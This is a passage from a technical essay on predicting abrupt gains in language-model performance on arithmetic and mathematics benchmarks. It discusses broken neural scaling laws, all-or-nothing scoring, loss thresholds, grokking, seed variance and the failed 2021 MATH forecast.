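By $x = 700$, a few correct answers suggest that one of the earlier breaks is near. But they do not help a forecaster choose between the curves in the second and fourth columns, which end with errors of 0.10 and 0.011. Even at $x = 1{,}000$, those two curves differ by only about 1.6 standard errors.

The algebra explains why. When $x$ is far below $d$, the quantity $(x/d)^{1/f}$ is tiny, and the curve is approximately

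$$y = \left(1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\right)^{-cf} \approx 1 - \left(c f d^{-1/f}\right) x^{1/f}.$$

Early results are therefore enough to estimate the exponent $1/f$ and the value of the whole product in brackets, but hardly enough to separate $c$ from $d$. A gentle slope that starts a little earlier produces the same first signs of progress as a steep slope that starts a little later. The two can be told apart only around the break, which fits the finding that even noiseless data had to reach about 415 examples. The fit to noisy data, unsurprisingly, needed points from well beyond the break.

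### Three limits on prediction

One of the three conclusions Caballero and colleagues draw from the experiment is that, for a sufficiently sharp break, the data must reach a certain scale before anyone can extrapolate perfectly, even with infinitely many seeds. This is true in practice, but it is probably not a mathematical limit. The BNSL is a smooth formula with a fixed number of constants, so a short stretch of an exact curve would determine the rest. The barrier at 415 in the simulation presumably reflects the limited precision of the computer and its fitting routine, and real experiments are far less precise. A forecaster also might not need perfect extrapolation, because it might be enough to know that error will fall below one half.

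*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* also concludes that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a further sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the data. The curves that break at 1,000 and 3,000 support this, and running a larger test would help little when the signal is so small. But the conclusion is almost true by definition, because it doesn't quantify "far enough" or "sharp". The approximation above can do so. With $f = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, error has already fallen by about 11% at half the scale of the break, compared with one part in 10,000 for the sharp curve. A forecaster with reason to expect smooth breaks would therefore be in a much better position, although there is no obvious way to know the sharpness in advance for a new task.

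The remaining conclusion is that points before a sharp break are often useless for extrapolation once the data extend far enough past it, so forecasters can sometimes discard them. The formula also supports this, because at a scale of 2,000 the curve that breaks sharply at 1,000 differs from the plain power law $1000/x$ by only about one part in 10,000. Anyone with good data from there onward could ignore everything earlier. Points before the break can still be useful in cases like the earlier example, which had only one point beyond it.

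Some of the paper's failed forecasts may be examples of these limits. Caballero and colleagues got unsatisfactory forecasts on some tasks in Caltech101, an image-recognition dataset, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They suspect that the largest-scale points used in those fits lay near or before a break, and that there were too few points to distinguish a break from noise. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by looking at the plots after the forecasts had failed. It would be more convincing if they had identified the unreliable forecasts in advance.

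### Can more seeds reveal a break earlier?

In online comments about the paper, Caballero says the formula can predict where the next break will happen if the break is smooth enough, but only with a very large number of seeds. The formula cannot predict the location of a break that is sharp enough.

Averaging over $N$ seeds reduces random variation in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the early signal of the break shrinks with the scale $x$ in proportion to $x^{1/f}$. To detect the same break from half the scale, a researcher would need $2^{2/f}$ times as many seeds, assuming the variation between seeds stays the same. That is 4 times as many for $f = 1$, 16 times for $f = 0.5$ and about a million times for $f = 0.1$.

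Detecting a smooth break is also easier than predicting what follows it. With $f = 1$, a curve that breaks at 1,000 with a final slope of −1 and one that breaks at 3,000 with a final slope of −3 both have an error of 0.952 at $x = 50$, to three decimal places. At $x = 10{,}000$, however, their errors are about 0.09 and 0.01. Telling the curves apart at $x = 50$ would take around 300,000 test questions, even if training introduced no randomness. So Caballero's "very large" seems right, and it applies even to breaks far smoother than the one in the numerical example above.

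The addition experiment offers a rough test. The workshop version averaged over more than 100 seeds per point and the later version over more than 1,000, which should have cut the random variation to about a third, yet both report the same threshold of 720 examples. This is weak evidence, because the thresholds may be only as precise as the spacing between training-set sizes allows, and the paper does not describe a separate search for a lower threshold with the additional seeds. Still, the noiseless simulation suggests that even unlimited seeds would have lowered the threshold only from 720 to about 415.

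No later study seems to have shown that extra seeds let forecasters predict a break in a large language model well in advance. Such a study would take an enormous amount of compute, because every seed requires another full training run. Adding test questions takes much less, and a program can generate unlimited arithmetic problems, but more questions cannot remove the variation between training runs. Measuring partial progress before whole answers are correct may be a more practical way to get an early signal.

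### A broader definition of "emergent"

Caballero and colleagues also use their formula to redefine "emergent" behaviour, and related terms such as "breakthrough" and "phase transition", as any scaling curve with at least one break. Nearly every curve in their paper is emergent under this definition. In the most extreme cases, they say, the slope changes greatly ($c_i$ is large in magnitude) and sharply ($f_i$ is small). Their example is four-digit addition.

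The definition is useful because it replaces a judgement about whether a chart looks surprising with something researchers can estimate, and because it separates the size of a change from its suddenness. It also makes clear that a curve can be emergent and still be predictable if the data reach far enough, even though "emergent" is often treated as a synonym for "unpredictable".

But the definition leaves out most of what people usually mean by "emergent". A curve that starts to improve more slowly has a break, so it counts as emergent even if no new ability has appeared. So does a curve that bends too gradually to surprise anyone. The label also depends on the measure. The invented models in the first section would be emergent on a plot of their wrong answers but not on a plot of their right ones. Reporting a break's estimated size, position and sharpness, with uncertainties, would be more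 informative than the label.

### What GPT-3 showed about arithmetic

The best-known early evidence of sudden improvement in arithmetic came from GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 2,000 random problems for each type of calculation. The models answered questions such as "What is 98 plus 45?", and only exactly correct answers counted. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contained 50 solved examples.

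| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The largest model was much less accurate on longer numbers, scoring 25–26% on four-digit addition and subtraction and 9–10% on five-digit problems. It also scored far lower on two-digit multiplication (29.2%) than on two-digit addition.

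The break would have been hard to predict from the six smallest models alone. A power law through the accuracies at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters predicts about 18% on two-digit addition for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.5%. On three-digit addition, the same method predicts about 2% for the largest model, which scored 80.4%. A two-point fit is crude, but a more elaborate method would have had little signal to extrapolate from, because the best of the six small models solved only 18 of the 2,000 three-digit problems.

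It is hard to tell how sharp the underlying break was because the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 13, with no model in between. A sudden jump and a fairly smooth climb could both fit the results. Accuracy also depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15% with no examples, 73% with one and 56% with 50. A forecaster who switched prompts between models could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for a break.

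The results do not seem to come mainly from memorised sums. The researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, and for subtraction they found only 2. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like failed attempts at calculation. However, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that arithmetic performance is strongly correlated with how often the numbers in a problem appear in text. A model can do some real calculation and still perform better with numbers it has seen often.

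GPT-3's addition scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, got 100% on a set of simple addition problems, and Gemma 2 9B got 98.5%. Neither model had been trained specifically for arithmetic beyond ordinary pretraining on text. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 got only 11.9% even on two-digit sums. The test sets differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it strongly suggests that a break at a particular number of parameters depends on the training recipe rather than on addition itself.

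### Does the tiny model tell us about large ones?

The small addition model and GPT-3 both improved abruptly, the first as its training data grew and the second as its number of parameters grew. The small model's architecture stayed the same, and it trained only on addition, whereas addition was a very small part of GPT-3's huge collection of training text. There is no reason to expect a break at 415 examples to correspond to any particular number of parameters or FLOPs.

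The models also receive numbers in different forms. The small model's ten-symbol vocabulary lets it work with individual digits. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* points out that GPT-3's tokenizer does not split numbers digit by digit, so GPT-3 may learn a different method of addition. In the same notes, inserting separators into the numbers made GPT-3 fail at a task it could otherwise do from solved examples.

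The number of examples needed to reach a break can also depend heavily on what a model has learned before. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that, with 1,000 arithmetic examples each, a GPT-3 model that had already learned from general text did significantly better than small models that started from scratch. The addition experiment deliberately leaves out this earlier learning.

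There is some evidence that the formula's shape also fits larger language models. The workshop version includes a BNSL extrapolation for these models on BIG-Bench arithmetic, with the number of parameters on the horizontal axis. But one fit does not show that breaks in large models are as sharp as the one in the small model, or that forecasters can usually anticipate them.

The limits on prediction apply to large models more readily than the measurements do, because they follow from the shape of the curve and the amount of noise. If a large model's accuracy has a break as sharp as those in the constructed example, results from well below the break will be just as uninformative, whatever is on the horizontal axis. The problem is likely to be worse in practice, because researchers can train a 200,000-parameter model a thousand times, while a developer may have only one run at each of a few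 large scales.

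## Why do accuracy curves on mathematical tasks bend?

The broken neural scaling law describes the shape of a curve but not what causes it. In mathematics, there are several possible causes. Benchmarks usually give no credit for a nearly correct answer, which can turn steady progress into a sudden jump in the score. Models may also learn some skills abruptly, or switch from memorising answers to working them out. Some training runs succeed and others fail by chance. Finally, the score on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems combines many curves with different shapes.

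These causes can act together, but forecasting depends on which one dominates. If a bend comes only from the scoring, a forecaster could extrapolate the smooth curve underneath it, but there may be no such curve if the learning itself bends.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose the answer to a sum has $L$ digits and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^L$. With five digits, the probabilities are as follows.

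| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

A model that gets half the digits right has learned a lot about addition, since guessing would get only one in ten right, but its accuracy on whole answers is still close to zero.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported emergent abilities are side effects of such scoring. It responds to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict these abilities.

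Their illustration starts with a loss per token that falls as a power law in the number of parameters, $\ell = (N/c)^{-a}$. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so $p = e^{-\ell}$ and

$$\text{accuracy} = p^L = \exp\bigl(-L\,(N/c)^{-a}\bigr).$$

When $N$ is small, nearly all answers are wrong and the error rate is flat at about 1. When $N$ is large, the error rate is approximately $L\,(N/c)^{-a}$, which is a straight line with slope $-a$ on logarithmic axes. The error curve therefore has a break even though the loss curve has none. Longer answers move the break to larger models, but they do not make accuracy rise more steeply when $N$ is plotted on a logarithmic axis. For any answer length $L$, going from 10% to 90% accuracy requires the loss per token to fall by a factor of about 22.

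To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. Scored by exact accuracy, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, the improvement looked smooth. They also generated enough extra test problems to show that even the smallest model scored above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

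They found the same pattern in published results. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. They also created the effect on purpose. A small network that reads handwritten digits improved smoothly with size, but appeared to gain an emergent ability when they gave credit only for reading a whole set of digits correctly.

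### Is the bend only in the scoring?

One common objection to partial credit is that users need exact answers. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34. But credit based on edit distance, counted in digits, would be arbitrary here, because 978 would get as much as 376 for having one wrong digit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also doubts that edit distance suits arithmetic.

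This objection is correct, but exact accuracy can be the right thing to care about and still cause the bend. Wei accepts that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict exact accuracy, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

A more serious problem is that some bends survive a change of measure. Wei gives the example of converting words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps remain in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues say that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and that breaks of the kind Caballero and colleagues describe may be real in some cases and products of the measure in others.

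GPT-3's three-digit addition scores from the previous section allow a rough check of the formula above. Under that formula, $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ equals $L$ times the loss per token, so it should fall along a single straight line on logarithmic axes.

| Parameters | Accuracy | $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 6.50 | – |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 4.71 | −0.08 |
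| 13 billion | 8.4% | 2.48 | −0.97 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 0.22 | −0.93 |

After undoing the effect of the scoring, the slope still becomes about twelve times steeper beyond 6.7 billion parameters. The smallest model solved only 3 of 2,000 problems, but noise does not explain the difference. Even if that model's true accuracy were a hundredth of the measured value, the early slope would be only about −0.22. The calculation assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, and GPT-3's tokens do not correspond to single digits. Still, a model guessing three digits at random would have a value of 6.9 in the third column, so the smallest model was barely better than guessing even on individual digits. The scoring probably accounts for part of GPT-3's jump, but the underlying learning also seems to have sped up.

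Schaeffer and colleagues could easily have missed this because they tested only four models, none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. A smooth curve can fit four points spaced so widely.

For word problems, $L$ counts steps of reasoning instead of digits, and the formula becomes harder to use. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher but who clears a one-metre hurdle only after a certain amount of training. A long chain of reasoning is like a row of hurdles that must all be cleared, and one wrong step can ruin everything after it. But nobody may know how to divide a hard problem into simple, predictable steps until someone has solved it. So it might be possible to predict a future model's loss perfectly but not which problems it will solve.

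### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted benchmark scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. On each of twelve benchmarks, the points from all three models fell on a single curve. When they plotted the same scores against compute, the models followed different curves on most tasks. Performance evidently depended on a model's loss, regardless of how the model reached it.

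Eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. The other four stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training, stayed close to the guessing level on all four.

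A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If loss falls with the number of parameters as $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$ and an ability appears only below a loss of $\eta$, then a model needs at least

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters to show it. Smaller models score at the floor even though their loss has been falling all along.

Du and colleagues also tried to rule out scoring as the cause. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that models gave to the correct option stayed at the guessing level until the same threshold. They then tried the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not real progress. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that gives each option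 a quarter averages 0.75, so the score can improve without the model getting any better at picking the right answer. They suspect that the smooth Brier curves in the "mirage" paper have the same flaw, with only the largest model scoring better than it would by giving every option equal probability.

However, they did not run these checks on GSM8K. A GSM8K solution needs several correct steps in a row, so all-or-nothing scoring could account for its flat stretch. The threshold on MMLU may be the point where a model learns the multiple-choice format, since other researchers have found that scores jump when this happens. Learning that format cannot explain the flat stretch on GSM8K, where the model writes out its own answer.

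The threshold is better evidence about where a bend occurs than about why it occurs. The figure of 2.2 holds only for the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used, since both affect the loss. It is also an average over all kinds of text, so the accuracy of a model trained on more mathematics would presumably start to rise at a different average loss. When the data is fixed, though, the link between loss and ability has held up well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite later work in which it held across different scales, architectures and even tokenizers.

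### Skills that models learn one at a time

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to explain how the average loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. They propose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =" takes one such skill, and completing a conversation between physicists takes many others.

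Their derivation needs only one strong assumption, that the usefulness of skills follows a power law. Let the $k$-th most common skill help with a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After a model has learned the first $n$ skills, the remaining avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

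If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a skill instead requires a minimum number of examples in the training data, $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, where $D$ is the amount of data, and the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. Both curves are smooth because they average over many small jumps.

Michaud and colleagues first showed that this can happen using 500 small artificial tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. As they enlarged the network or its training set, the network learned each task abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss followed a power law.

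The evidence from real language models was more mixed. The researchers measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for the Pythia family, openly available models of different sizes. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. On most, it fell at several sizes, which fits the theory only if predicting a typical token draws on several skills. This makes the theory difficult to refute, because a sudden drop counts as one skill and a gradual decline counts as many.

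A firmer test of the model is how well it predicts scaling exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes an alternative "domino" model, in which the two exponents are equal. This seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the domino model fully describes scaling either.

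Mathematical problems combine skills. A word problem may require reading a story, choosing an operation and calculating reliably, and a model cannot solve it until it has learned the rarest of these skills. Under the assumptions above, a skill ten times further down the list requires ten times as many parameters. If most of a benchmark depends on one such skill, most of its problems become solvable at about the same scale, and the overall score rises quickly from its floor even though the model began acquiring the other skills at much smaller scales. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that splitting the loss by type of example reveals breakthroughs that are hidden in the average.

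The theory also implies that enlarging a model will not always help. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the same argument, notes that repeating a dataset adds no new rare skills to it. A model would then fail to learn a mathematical technique that appears too few times in the training text, however many parameters it had.

### From memorising to calculating

A model can solve arithmetic problems by remembering the answers or by carrying out a general procedure, and only the procedure works on new problems. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that small transformers sometimes switch from memory to a procedure very late in training. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, and tested it on the other half. The model had almost memorised its half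 within 1,000 training steps, but it showed very little ability on the other half until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to master it. They named this delayed success grokking.

On a task that combined rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the table available for training, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical time to success by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training five to eight times longer. With a fixed number of steps, a small reduction in data can therefore turn success into failure, which would appear as a sharp break on a curve of accuracy against data. The break at about 415 examples in the previous section's small addition model may have a similar cause.

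Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took such a network apart to see what it had learned. Their one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of all pairs. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles, much as one finds the time nine hours after five o'clock by turning the hand of a clock. For each possible answer $c$, it then computed

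$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. It used five different values of $k$ and added the results, so that the five waves reinforced each other at the right answer and mostly cancelled elsewhere. When the researchers deleted those five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Deleting the other 95% of frequencies made it slightly better.

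The researchers could then track how the procedure formed during training. The network first memorised its training examples, then gradually built the circular method alongside the memorised answers, and finally discarded those answers. Test accuracy jumped in the last phase, at around 10,000 passes through the data, after the general method was already in place. Measures based on the five frequencies had been improving continuously before the jump. To find this gradual improvement, however, the researchers had to know the algorithm, which they had worked out from a network that had already succeeded.

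It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Power and colleagues saw long delays mainly when the training set was close to the smallest that worked. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Large models also see most of their text only once, which leaves less opportunity to memorise it. Du and colleagues never repeated 93% of their documents, although they suggest that a model could already have fitted some patterns, such as addition, while still learning the rest of its data. Grokking is good evidence that a general algorithm can abruptly replace memorisation, but much weaker evidence that this happens when a language model starts to solve word problems.

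### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Most scaling curves have only one training run at each model size, so random variation between runs can bend them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured this effect by training 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking which digits belonged together, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

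At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. For example, if successful runs score 90% and failed ones score zero, raising the success rate from 40% to 60% lifts the average from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. A researcher with a single run at each size would probably see a jump, and the size at which it appeared could vary widely by luck. On a similar counting task, some seeds produced almost straight scaling curves and others produced sudden jumps.

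The split between successful and failed runs appeared suddenly, which gradual changes in luck do not explain. No model succeeded below a certain capacity. Once models had three layers, or two attention heads (the components that look back at earlier tokens) per layer, some runs did very well while others still failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a forecaster who saw one failed run at the threshold could wrongly conclude that the model was too small to learn the task.

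The split does not come from the scoring method either, because the researchers still found two groups when they replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. They got a similar result on MMLU with a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, after resetting its final layers in 80 different ways and training it further. Across these runs, the loss on MMLU questions fell into separate clusters, while the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the task reliably from the same data.

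*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely mechanism. The researchers studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The ability appeared suddenly at a random point in training, though some small models never acquired it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. Its appearance coincided with attention heads learning to attend to the right earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the model's previous checkpoint, most of the ability appeared there too.

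Luck of this kind should matter less for a benchmark that draws on many unrelated skills, since good luck on some would partly offset bad luck on others. It could matter a lot if most problems depend on one skill that a run may or may not acquire. Neither study tested GSM8K or MATH. The addition experiment by Caballero and colleagues averages over many seeds, so it doesn't depend on a single run, but an average can also hide a split between runs that learned the skill and runs that didn't.

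### Easy and hard problems in one score

A benchmark score is an average over problems, and each kind of problem can have its own curve. In the invented benchmark below, a third of the problems take 2 steps, a third take 10 and a third take 50, and the model has the same probability of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting each step right | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | Whole benchmark |
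|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 35% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% | 61% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 98% |

The total rises more gradually than the curve for the 10-step or the 50-step problems, because the easy problems start to improve early and the hard ones are still improving late. On a benchmark with only 50-step problems, the same model would appear to learn nothing and then improve very suddenly. If the benchmark had only very easy and very hard problems, the gap in difficulty could create bends in the total, which would rise, pause and rise again.

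Real arithmetic tests show the same unevenness. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) measured accuracy separately by the number of digits and the number of operations. When models wrote out their reasoning, several curves flattened near zero as the number of operations grew. The paper therefore compares rates of decline only for two to four operations, and warns that floor and ceiling effects can still distort the rates in that range.

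Performance on easy and hard problems sometimes moves in opposite directions as models grow. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six datasets, including BIG-Bench arithmetic, by difficulty. As model size increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled, so overall performance stayed flat, then rose sharply once both groups were improving. This seems less relevant to GSM8K or MATH, where weak models already score near zero and have little room to get worse.

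### Telling the explanations apart

An accuracy curve alone cannot separate these causes, since each of them can produce a flat stretch followed by a climb. Other measurements can.

| Cause | What a researcher would expect to see |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | The loss on the correct answer falls along a smooth curve while exact accuracy bends |
| Loss threshold | Models of different sizes, trained on the same data, leave the floor at the same loss |
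| Separate skills | The loss on particular kinds of token drops abruptly, earlier for common skills than for rare ones |
| Memorisation giving way to an algorithm | The model does well on training examples long before it does well on new ones |
| Luck | Repeated runs at one size fall into two groups |
| Mixed difficulty | Curves for separate levels of difficulty have different shapes from the total |

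Several of these patterns can appear together. For example, if a model gains a rare skill at a certain loss, there will be both a loss threshold and an abrupt drop on some tokens. Telling the causes apart usually takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time, and published results rarely allow that. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalysed released benchmark curves to test its theory of why abilities appear when they do, and concluded that the curves could not settle the question. Even if every task follows a smooth power law, two tasks can cross a threshold in either order, depending on their exponents, starting heights and limits. The paper calls for experiments that control how tasks depend on one another and repeat training with several seeds.

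Recent work suggests that measurement alone does not explain the bends. Lourie and colleagues conclude that well-chosen measures reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it, and cite an earlier study of theirs in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. In the seed experiments, too, the runs still fell into two groups under continuous measures. But these results come mostly from small models and artificial tasks, and do not show how much of the bend on a mathematics benchmark would remain after correcting for the scoring.

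Lourie and colleagues also point to poorly chosen training settings as a cause. They found that small models were much more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could not see any scaling law in the loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. If researchers put the same modest effort into tuning every model, the small ones will look worse than they should, and the curve may appear to bend where it would be straight if every model were well tuned.

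A decisive experiment for GSM8K and MATH would be to train several well-tuned models at each size on the same data, then record both the loss on correct solutions and the final accuracy at each difficulty level. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment at the scales where accuracy on these benchmarks starts to rise from near zero.

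## Why did the 2021 forecast for competition mathematics fail?

In the paper that introduced the MATH benchmark, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a language model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to solve 40% of the problems if the trend in their results continued. The next year, Google researchers reached 43% with a model of 62 billion parameters, about 24 orders of magnitude fewer. The forecast failed mostly because researchers soon changed how they trained and tested models, so the trend no longer applied. The trend was also based on very little data. The curve relating accuracy to model size may have bent upward as well, but that alone would not have brought 40% within reach.

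### Where the number came from

The trend comes from four models in the GPT-2 family, the predecessor of GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues trained them first on AMPS, a large set of mathematics exercises they compiled, and then on MATH's training problems.

| Parameters | Average accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

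A log-linear trend adds the same number of percentage points each time the number of parameters grows tenfold. The largest model has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 1.5 points higher, so the rate is

$$\frac{6.9 - 5.4}{\log_{10} 15} \approx 1.28 \text{ points per tenfold increase.}$$

Reaching 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases. Multiplying 1.5 billion by $10^{26}$ gives roughly $10^{35}$.

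The models span a factor of 15 in size, and the forecast extends their trend by a factor of $10^{26}$, so small changes to the calculation have enormous effects. The Chinchilla extrapolation, by comparison, went nearly 200 times beyond its data.

| Basis of the extrapolation | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|
| Line through the smallest and largest GPT-2 models | $10^{35}$ |
| The same line, allowing for sampling error | $10^{25}$ to $10^{79}$ |
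| Power law through the same two models | $4 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Line through two GPT-3 models | $10^{29}$ |

The second row allows for sampling error. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4 points. The third row assumes that each tenfold increase multiplies accuracy by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. Both assumptions fit the four scores fairly well, but their extrapolations differ by a factor of more than $10^{17}$. In number theory and intermediate algebra, the largest GPT-2 model scored slightly lower than the smallest, so a line through those scores would never reach 40%.

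The last row shows GPT-3 models that were given eight solved problems in the prompt, with answers but no working, and had no extra training in mathematics. They scored 3.0% with 13 billion parameters and 5.2% with 175 billion. The largest model in the study did slightly worse than a GPT-2 model with less than a thousandth of its parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had good reason not to fit one trend line to both families, since the two were trained and tested differently. But the comparison should have been a warning that size was not the main factor in these scores.

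All the scores were also near the bottom of the scale. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about 15% of the easiest problems and 4% of the hardest. As the addition experiments showed, it is hard to predict from such low scores where a curve will steepen or how far it will climb. The BNSL would not have helped, because four points are too few to fit even one break.

### What Minerva changed

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, the model that passed 40%. The researchers built it by continuing to train Google's general-purpose PaLM models on a dataset with 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and they took care to keep the formulas that ordinary text cleaning often destroys. At test time, the prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, and Minerva wrote out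 its own solution before answering. Its best results came from writing many solutions to each problem (64 for the largest model and 256 for the others) and submitting the most common answer.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM column shows the effect of size without the extra training on mathematics. Extending the 2021 line to 540 billion parameters gives a forecast of about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%, so greater size alone did not beat the forecast. The comparison is rough because PaLM had not trained on AMPS or on MATH's training problems.

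The PaLM results, however, show a hint of a bend. PaLM gained about 4.1 points per tenfold increase in parameters, roughly three times the rate in the GPT-2 results. Even at that rate, reaching 40% would require around $10^{19}$ parameters. A power law through the two larger PaLM models gives a much lower figure of about 60 trillion, which is still over a hundred times the size of the largest PaLM.

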